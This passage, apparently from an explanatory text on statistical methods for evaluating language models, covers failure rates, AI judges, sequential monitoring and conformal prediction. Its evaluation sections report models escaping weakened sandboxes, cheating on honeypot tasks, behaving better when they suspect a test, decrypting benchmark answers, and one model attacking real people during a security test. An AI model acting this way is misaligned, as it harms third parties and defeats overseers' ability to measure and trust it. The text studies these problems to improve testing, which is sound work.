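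Some loss of diversity is therefore desirable. On programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed more than 90% of the loss to the removal of wrong answers. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. Convergence can also reinforce errors. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer.

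Matching can fail on matters of taste too. If the 30% who chose tea did so by mistake, matching would preserve their mistakes. Even if their preference is real, a chatbot that randomly suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time gives users what they want only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always suggesting coffee would satisfy 70% of users. Matching makes more sense when the model stands in for a population, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish. A chatbot serving an individual user would do better to find out what that person wants.

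Tuning can damage a model's ability to express a minority view on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favor one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual freedom over the interests of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when told to answer from the opposite point of view.

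Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. In the one model tested, a little extra training on identifying that answer raised its success at following instructions to express a given view from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed largely the same. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what strong training pressure can do but doesn't measure how far deployed models have lost this ability.

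Dierking and colleagues also propose letting the developer set a target share for each perspective, separately from the reward. If ordinary RLHF would give a perspective the share $p$ and the target is $q$, the best compromise gives it a share proportional to

$$p^{1-a}q^{a},$$

where $a$ runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If RLHF would suggest coffee 99% of the time and the target is 70%, then $a=0.5$ gives 94%. Because the target applies to perspectives, having ten ways to suggest tea no longer gives tea an advantage.

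In a preliminary test, the method's practical version moved a small Llama model closer to its target while increasing the reward on a different value. To save computation, this version matches the target across all relevant prompts combined. A chatbot could therefore meet a 70–30 target by always giving the majority view on 70% of questions and always giving the minority view on the rest, so everyone who asked the same question would still get the same answer.

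## Measuring how often a model misbehaves

Preference data can show what people want from a model, but a developer also has to check how often the finished model misbehaves. In November 2026 Anthropic reported such a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it ran as an agent in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

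Each of these rates comes from a sample and is meant to apply to a larger set of situations, called the population. For the sandbox test, the natural population is the scenarios that Anthropic might have produced in the same way, not the tasks that customers give the model, few of which involve a sandbox weakened on purpose. Rates from ordinary use can be much lower. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. This figure doesn't conflict with the sandbox rate, because the two describe different behavior in different populations.

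### The standard error of a rate

If a model fails in a share $p$ of $n$ independent scenarios, the standard error of that rate is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 scenarios and a rate of 3.1%, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.2%. The formula works badly when there are few failures. For one failure in 100 scenarios, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%, which includes negative rates, which are impossible. An exact calculation gives 0.03% to 5.4%.

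To compare two models tested on separate scenarios, an analyst adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the 95% interval for the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would run from 1.7 points in favor of Mythos to 1.3 points in favor of Opus. Detecting a true difference between 3.1% and 3.3% with 80% power, at the 5% level, would take

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.031\times0.969+0.033\times0.967]}{0.002^2}\approx 121{,}600$$

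scenarios per model. For the difference between 3.1% and 39%, a few dozen would do. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, likewise reports an improvement. The comparison with Mythos 5 supports that description, but the 0.2-point gap from Opus 5.5 is too small to support a ranking without an enormous test.

Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of scenarios required, because some are harder than others for any model. Suppose both models fail in 2.1% of scenarios, Mythos alone fails in 1.0% and Opus alone in 1.2%. Only scenarios where exactly one model fails contribute to the difference, and the required number falls to about 43,000, which is still a very large test.

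### Scenarios that come in clusters

These calculations assume independent scenarios, but developers often write many versions of one situation or run the same situation several times. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, about two per scenario. The correction that widened the PRISM intervals applies too. If the outcomes of two sessions on one scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,300 sessions provide about as much information as 1,530 independent ones.

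An analyst doesn't have to guess the correlation. Let $y_i$ be 1 if session $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar y$ be the overall failure rate. The clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each cluster $g$ and only then squares them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose a developer writes ten versions of each of 100 situations and finds 31 failures in the 1,000 sessions. If three situations account for 30 of the failures and a fourth accounts for the last one, the clustered standard error is 1.7 percentage points, about three times the ordinary one. The developer has then found three or four weak spots rather than 31 independent failures. Because so few situations produced failures, even the confidence interval based on the clustered standard error is rough.

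Repeating each scenario reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model's random output. If a model fails 31% of the time in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest, running each of 1,000 scenarios once estimates its overall failure rate with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points. Running each scenario ten times reduces the standard error to 0.33, but more runs cannot bring it below 0.29. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios, so a developer who needs more precision should write new ones.

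### What a clean record can establish

When a test finds no failures, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean certainty. A better approach is to look for the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced a clean record. A model with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% limit:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

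After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%. The developer would need three million trials without a failure to get the limit below one in a million. Clustering also raises the limit. If the 3,000 trials were ten near-copies of each of 300 scenarios, the limit could be close to 1%.

The bound also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. If a monitor catches a share $s$ of failures and detects none in $n$ sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/(sn)$. A monitor that catches one failure in ten gives a limit ten times higher than a perfect monitor. Deception is by nature hard to detect, and developers cannot measure $s$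 on failures that nobody has found.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

A developer can learn more from each prompt by estimating the probability that the model will fail on it, instead of recording one pass or failure. When the failure is a specific output, such as a particular password, the developer can compute this probability directly from the next-token distribution. The developer then extrapolates from the prompts with the highest failure probabilities in the sample to worse ones. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood, describes when the upper end of a distribution is regular enough for this extrapolation to work.

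Suppose 10% of prompts have a failure probability above one in 100 million, 1% are above one in a million, and 0.1% are above one in 10,000. Each time the prompts get ten times rarer, the failure probability gets 100 times higher. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 makes the model fail almost every time, and the overall failure rate is about 20 in a million requests. A conventional test that ran 1,000 of these prompts once each would have a 98% chance of finding no failures, and from that we could conclude only that the rate was below 0.3%.

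The forecast is sensitive to the pattern at the top. If each step beyond the 0.1% mark multiplied the probability by 30 instead of 100, the forecast would be about six failures per million requests. A more serious problem is that the worst prompts may work differently from those in the sample. If users find a trick that disables the model's safety training, and no sampled prompt resembles it, the fitted curve contains no information about it.

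### Correcting an AI judge

Developers often have a second language model read the transcripts and label the failures, because human review is slow and expensive. Adding more AI labels narrows the confidence interval for the failure rate but doesn't correct the second model's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the AI labels with a small random sample that people have also labeled, to correct for those mistakes.

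Suppose an AI judge flags 5% of 10,000 transcripts. In another 500 randomly chosen transcripts, the judge flags 26 and human reviewers find 17 failures. Sixteen transcripts are in both groups, so the judge raised ten false alarms and missed one failure. The human rate in this sample is 3.4% and the judge's is 5.2%, so the judge overstates the rate by 1.8 points. Subtracting that from 5% gives a corrected estimate of 3.2%.

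The variance of the corrected estimate has two parts:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{judge})}{10{,}000}+\frac{\text{Var}(\text{human}-\text{judge})}{500}.$$

The second part dominates. The 95% interval is 1.8% to 4.6%, only slightly narrower than the 1.8% to 5.0% from the human labels alone. The judge's labels alone would have given a much narrower interval, 4.6% to 5.4%, that is probably wrong.

A refinement gives the judge less influence when its labels are noisy. The analyst multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight $\lambda$:

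$$\hat p=\underbrace{3.4\%}_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,(5.0\%-5.2\%).$$

With $\lambda=0$ the judge has no effect, and $\lambda=1$ gives the basic method. Here the variance is smallest when $\lambda$ is about 0.58, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 4.4%. Without a judge, the same precision would take about 1,080 human labels, roughly twice as many as were used.

The reviewers must read a random sample of transcripts, or one with known selection probabilities. If they checked only the transcripts the judge flagged, they would find its false alarms but not the failures it missed. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, which is questionable for long agent transcripts, where reviewers may miss a forbidden action that takes up only one line.

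### Monitoring that never stops

After release, a developer may want to check the failure rate every day and act as soon as it looks too high. Repeating an ordinary test this way produces too many false alarms. An analyst who runs a test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, rejects a true null about 19% of the time, and that probability approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

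Sequential tests solve the problem by keeping a running score, which works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null. Take the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and suppose the developer wants to detect a rate of 0.4%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by $0.004/0.001=4$, and each session without a failure multiplies it by $0.996/0.999\approx0.997$. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is

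$$0.001\times\frac{0.004}{0.001}+0.999\times\frac{0.996}{0.999}=1,$$

so the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then states that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. The developer can look after every session and raise the alarm when the score reaches 20.

Three failures in the first 300 sessions give a score of 26, which triggers the alarm. If the third failure came only at session 500, the score would be 14 and monitoring would continue. When the true rate is 0.4%, the alarm takes between 1,200 and 1,700 sessions on average.

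The sessions don't have to be independent, but the null hypothesis requires the chance of failure to be at most 0.1% in every session, whatever happened before. One user who repeats a successful attack can therefore set off the alarm even if the long-run average failure rate is acceptable, though a developer would probably want to know about that user anyway.

### Intervals for rankings

Developers and customers often care about which model is best, but a ranking doesn't show how close the models are. An analyst can give each model a range of ranks by comparing it with every other model. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios per model, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would each have a rank of 1 or 2, and Mythos 5 would be third. Twenty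 models form 190 pairs, so the analyst also has to allow for testing many pairs at once.

Many rankings come from AI judges that compare two answers at a time, and a Bradley–Terry model combines their verdicts. The judges often favor an answer because of where it appears. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe a DeepSeek model that chose the first of two answers more than 99% of the time when shown the same pair in both orders. They prove that the usual remedy, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, still leaves a distortion.

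Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity to quality might prefer a slightly better answer 62% of the time. The biased judge picks that answer 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. Averaging over the two orders removes the preference for first place but makes the judge look almost indifferent to quality. When the answers are close to equal in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of $1-D^2$, where $D$ is the difference between its rates of choosing the first and second of two equal answers. Here $D=0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the judge appears to have 36% of its true sensitivity. A developer who drops judges that appear insensitive could therefore drop one that distinguishes quality well.

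OSCAR jointly estimates quality scores and each judge's bias toward position, length and its own model family. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, correcting for position bias moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes. The method clusters the verdicts by prompt, and in simulations with known parameters its 95% intervals for win probabilities covered the true values 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. With real judges, the data can't always separate family bias from quality. Liu, Liu and colleagues show that in some designs a change in one exactly offsets a change in the other. A sample of human verdicts would help separate them.

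AI judges can also produce cycles among the models they compare. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt several times, have a judge compare all the models on every version, and discard versions with too many cycles before fitting the ranking. Discarding these versions should make the ranking more stable, but it also changes which prompts the ranking covers. If cycles are common on prompts where models have different strengths, the final ranking describes the remaining prompts, on which the models are easier to rank.

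### Certificates and false certificates

Some alignment methods build a statistical test into training. The developer sets a constraint, such as a failure rate of at most 1%, and an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%. The algorithm trains a candidate model and tests it on data held back from training. It releases the model only if the upper confidence limit for the failure rate meets the constraint, and otherwise returns nothing. A model that violates the constraint therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. Under the zero-failure bound, 299 independent trials without a failure are enough to meet the 1% limit.

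*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, gives a common proof framework for such methods and shows one way the guarantee can fail. Developers often rely on proxy data, such as inferred feedback or a learned evaluator's verdicts. These proxies can introduce dependencies that the proof assumes are absent, so a system can appear certified while it violates its constraint. The paper also derives conditions under which a certificate is valid again.

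If an evaluator misses half of all failures, an upper limit of 1% on the rate of detected failures means a limit of 2% on the true rate. A developer who knows the miss rate can easily make this correction. But if the developer has also trained the model against this evaluator, training removes the failures the evaluator catches and leaves the rest, so a miss rate measured on an older model is now too low. Human labels on a fresh random sample of the final model's answers would avoid this problem, but would require much more labeling when failures are rare.

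Repeated attempts weaken a certificate too. If a developer tests 20 candidates whose failure rates are just above 1%, each on 299 fresh scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer has to account for the failed candidates, for example by dividing the 5% risk among all 20.

### Tests that the model recognizes

Every method so far assumes that the test scenarios resemble the situations where the model will be used. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

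Let $a$ be the share of test sessions in which the model treats the situation as a test, and $b$ the share in real use. Let $f_1$ be its failure rate when it does so and $f_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If these two rates are the same in testing and in real use, then

$$\text{test rate}-\text{real rate}=(a-b)(f_1-f_0).$$

The number of scenarios does not appear in this formula, so a larger sample narrows the interval around the test rate but does not change the gap between the two rates. The gap disappears only if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings or behaves the same way whether or not it suspects one.

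The AISI figure is evidence about $a$, though a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has a stricter measure, in which an AI investigator examines the model's internal states and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Without an estimate of this effect, $f_1-f_0$, the prevalence figures can't be used to correct a failure rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

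To estimate how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior, an experiment can change only what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result also bears on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. peralice's post calls its findings tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

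Suppose those rates are accurate, and the model treats 96% of test sessions but only 10% of real sessions as tests. The test would then show a cheating rate of 8%, while the rate in real sessions would be 31%. That 23-point gap is much larger than the sampling error in a test of 1,000 scenarios, which is less than two points either way.

Awareness of being tested can also distort comparisons between models. On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But peralice judged that Fable lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus did, and found it cheating on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Fable's lower cheating rate on the benchmark may therefore reflect a better ability to spot honeypots. Recognizing a test can inflate capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus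 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

The bias may also make a model look less safe than it is. During a security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In such cases, the belief that nothing is real could make harmful behavior more common in tests than in use. But the model also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model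 reasons that the situation is a simulation.

Developers can reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by building tests from records of real sessions. They can also avoid it by sampling real use directly, but this finds failures only after they have happened and depends on monitors that can recognize them. AISI's testing indicates that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If monitors catch a smaller share of failures in each new model, the recorded failure rate can fall while the true rate stays the same.

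## Error guarantees for individual answers

A failure rate describes a model's answers as a whole, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose wants to know whether that particular answer is right. Conformal prediction partly solves this problem by ranking a new answer among answers that people have already checked, then using the ranking to decide what to show. Su mentions it as a way to measure the uncertainty of a black-box model.

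### Split conformal prediction with ten answers

The developer first chooses a score. In this example, software splits each chatbot answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. People then check every claim in a set of calibration answers. For each answer, the developer records the highest score that any false claim received. This is the answer's cutoff, because deleting every claim that scores at or below it leaves only true claims. Suppose ten calibration answers have these cutoffs:

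0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, 0.91.

The next step is to turn the cutoffs into one threshold for new answers. With $n$ calibration answers and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the cutoff in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For an error rate of 20%, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth cutoff, 0.66. If a new answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.81, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.33, the software deletes the last two.

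The new answer also has a cutoff, but it is unknown. If all eleven answers are exchangeable, the new cutoff is equally likely to take any of the eleven positions in the ranking, by the same argument that gives the rank p-value. With probability 9/11, or 81.8%, it is no higher than the ninth calibration cutoff, and the software then deletes every false claim. If there are no ties, this probability always lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. As with the rank p-value, the guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the software then deletes more true claims.

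A stricter target removes more of the answer. For 90%, the threshold is the tenth cutoff, 0.91, and only one of the five claims remains. For 95%, the threshold would be the eleventh cutoff, but there are only ten, so the software has to delete every claim. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration answers.

The method is called "split" conformal prediction because the developer keeps the calibration answers separate from the data used to design the score. The 81.8% is an average over both new questions and possible calibration sets. Across sets of ten answers, the true figure varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration answers, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

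### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this way of filtering answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They had GPT-4 respond to 50 prompts from each of three datasets (biographies, Google search questions and mathematics problems) and checked the claims by hand. The best practical way they found to score a claim was to ask GPT-4 for five more answers to the same prompt and count how many supported it.

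About a quarter of the original biographies were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average closely matched the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 points because each calibration set had only 25 answers.

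In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to compute $i^5+i^{-25}+i^{45}$. It evaluated the middle term incorrectly and gave $3i$ as the total. The filter deleted the false step and left the sum for the user to finish, which is a reasonable outcome. The result was worse for a biography of a Colombian high jumper, where the filter removed every claim and left the user with a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to try a search engine.

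An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. A filter that returned nothing for 80% of questions and left an error in half of the remaining answers would meet a 90% target (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, the accuracy of those answers, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. They tested models that had reference texts to work from, and found that strict targets often produced empty or unhelpful answers. Small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim were about as good as large language models at scoring claims, and used less than a hundredth of the computation.

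Deleting claims can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy called coherent factuality, which maps the logical dependencies between claims and keeps only sets in which no claim depends on a deleted one. The method assumes that the developer knows the true dependencies, which may not be possible in practice. Even when claims are independent, the guarantee may not cover the final text. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to rewrite the surviving claims as prose, and the guarantee covers that prose only if GPT-4 adds no new claims.

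*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses among complete answers instead of editing them. The software generates several answers, scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the scores within each answer. It then chooses among the answers whose product exceeds a calibrated threshold, or can decline to answer. On biographies and mathematics problems, this met the error targets and gave more useful answers than filtering, especially where claims depended on each other.

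### Guarantees for each group

The basic guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all questions. For example, a medical chatbot might receive 800 questions about common diseases and 200 about rare ones. If its filtered answers are fully correct for 780 of the common questions and 120 of the rare ones, it meets a 90% target overall, but only 60% of its answers about rare diseases are fully correct. A conditional guarantee would require 90% in each group.

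No method can give a 90% guarantee for every possible question without strong assumptions or nearly empty answers, but guarantees for a limited number of groups of questions are feasible. Calibrating each group separately is the simplest approach, but it requires enough labeled answers in every group. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, instead fit one threshold function to all the data, which also works when groups overlap.

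Their function relies on an unequal penalty. For a 90% target, a threshold $q$ and a calibration cutoff $s$, the penalty is

$$0.9\,(s-q)\ \text{ if } s>q, \qquad 0.1\,(q-s)\ \text{ if } s\le q.$$

A threshold that is too low is therefore penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The total penalty is smallest when 10% of the cutoffs lie above $q$. If $q$ can depend on the group, it is smallest when 10% of the cutoffs in each group lie above that group's $q$. The new answer's cutoff is unknown, so the method includes a trial value for it in the fit, which makes the guarantee valid for finite samples, not just approximately.

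Cherian and colleagues tested their method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions and its biographies of 8,516 people. They allowed up to three false claims in each biography, because their scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims. With a single threshold, reliability varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method removed most of this variation by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

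They also trained a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target on the medical questions, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Another version fixes the amount of text to keep and lets the guarantee vary. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, but the software could show nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee. Showing the lower guarantee is honest, but a patient would still have to check the answer.

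In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to delete fewer claims while keeping the error rate fixed. They average the confidence scores of three language models with fitted weights, then sort the claims by score and multiply the scores in order. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80 give running products of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. They calibrate the threshold within each group.

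At a 90% target on medical questions, the new method kept 50% of claims, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's. Comparing it with the 2% figure may exaggerate the improvement, since Cherian and colleagues kept 24% on the same benchmark with the older frequency score. The results also show why group guarantees matter. At an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's method achieved only 73% on the third of questions most likely to produce false claims, while the new method achieved 80%.

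### Selecting answers to trust

A hospital that uses AI to draft X-ray reports may prefer to leave the drafts intact and find out which ones it can use. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select such answers while limiting the false discovery rate, here the expected share of selected answers that are bad. They train a simple model to predict from features such as the agreement among repeated answers whether an answer is good. For each new answer $j$, they then compute

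$$p_j=\frac{1+\text{number of bad calibration answers that score at least as high as } j}{n+1},$$

where $n$ counts all the calibration answers, good and bad.

Suppose there are ten calibration answers, four of them bad, and the bad ones have predicted scores of 0.71, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.22. Five new answers score 0.93, 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. The top three score higher than every bad calibration answer, so each has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. The other two have p-values of 2/11 and 4/11. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, where $m$ is the number of new answers, and selects the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values. For $\alpha=0.2$, the largest such $k$ is 3, where the limit is 0.12, so the procedure selects the top three. If only two answers had scored higher than every bad one, the limit for them would have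 been 0.08, which is below their p-value of 0.09, and the procedure would have selected none.

On 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers were bad. With a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, the method selected half of the model's good answers. At the same limit, the method selected almost none from OPT-13B, an older model whose answers were bad about half the time. A few hundred labeled answers were enough for both the prediction model and the calibration.

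Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many answers a system must withhold even with a perfect score. If the model's error rate is $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha<\mu$, the share is at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is for at most 10% of the kept answers to be wrong. A method whose score ranked every right answer above every wrong one could keep the 60 right answers and about seven wrong ones, and would withhold the remaining third. On one set of search questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time, so any valid method would have to withhold at least 78% of their answers to meet the same target. A developer can calculate this minimum from the error rate and the target before building anything.

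*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) extends selection to labels written by AI. On a set of programming problems with a 5% error target, it accepted all of a Qwen3 model's answers, while an older method accepted 1% of them. Accepting every answer can meet the target only when nearly all of them are right, so the result mainly shows how conservative the older method was. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) handles answers that arrive one at a time and can withdraw an earlier acceptance, which helps only if nobody has acted on the answer yet.

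Developers often have more than one requirement, and *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) shows that they can't simply combine separate selections. For example, one list might contain 100 answers selected as accurate and another 100 selected as harmless, with ten mistakes in each. If only 20 answers appear on both lists, all 20 could be mistakes, ten of them inaccurate and the other ten harmful.

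### Calibrated confidence

Conformal methods don't need confidence scores to be accurate probabilities, but a user who sees "90% confident" will read the number as one. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Cherian and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain and sees rain on 70% of those days. The expected calibration error, a common measure of the mismatch, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model is right on 70 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, and on 60 of 100 given with 60% confidence, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

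Calibration differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 75% confidence for every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. If it instead stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but a conformal method could separate the two groups perfectly.

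Preference tuning can damage calibration by the same mechanism that suppresses minority preferences. Suppose a pretrained model gives its favored answers a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If tuning multiplies the log-odds by four, the probability rises to 97%, but the answers are still right only 70% of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that the match was much worse after post-training, which included RLHF.

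Other studies have found overconfidence but did not isolate its cause. Kotte found average confidence of 74% to 97% in tasks where error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, but did not compare models before and after tuning. Gui and colleagues found that when they selected answers by a model's own estimate of their correctness, errors exceeded the target. LLaMA-2-13B-chat seemed more overconfident than OPT-13B, and they suggest this may be because LLaMA-2-13B-chat is more capable. But Meta had also tuned it on human preferences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of tuning.

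Temperature scaling is a simple repair in which the developer divides the log-odds by a number $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labeled questions. In the example above, $T=4$ turns 97% back into 70%. The ranking of the possible answers to a question stays the same, so the model's top choice doesn't change. But one value of $T$ can't fix a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history. A more flexible repair replaces each stated confidence with the observed accuracy of labeled answers that had similar confidence. The version of Cherian and colleagues' method that varies the guarantee calibrates its probabilities within chosen groups of questions. Ji and colleagues still list as an open problem why some model designs give calibrated outputs and others don't.

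### New questions and imperfect labels

All these repairs and guarantees depend on labeled answers that resemble the new ones. Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and tested them on another in 16 combinations where the error rate was above the target. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, and so did thresholds that adjusted after each answer. A sequential test that received feedback on whether each answer was right correctly certified none of the 16, but such complete feedback is rare outside experiments.

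Changing the model can also invalidate a guarantee. Chen and colleagues filtered a small open model's answers with a threshold calibrated on answers from GPT-4, and accuracy fell below the target, most in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

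If the developer knows how the questions have changed, giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones can help. Noh and colleagues calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones, with a target accuracy of 80%. Accuracy in three groups fell to 68%, 65% and 77%. Reweighting changed these to 76%, 84% and 75%, which was better overall, but two groups were still below the target. The correction assumes that similar questions still produce equally reliable answers, so it would not help if the facts had changed.

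What a 90% guarantee means also depends on how the labeler defines "correct". Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims as well as factual ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which tests filtering on 60 questions that require combining several documents, counts even irrelevant claims as failures.

Automatic labels can be even looser. Gui and colleagues counted a trivia answer as good if its word overlap with the reference answer was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that rule, "the Battle of Britain" would pass when the right answer is "the Battle of Hastings", because three of the four words match. In their X-ray test, a report passed if software found that it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a certified report could be wrong about two. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge its own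 medical answers against reference answers, some of which were also written by a language model.

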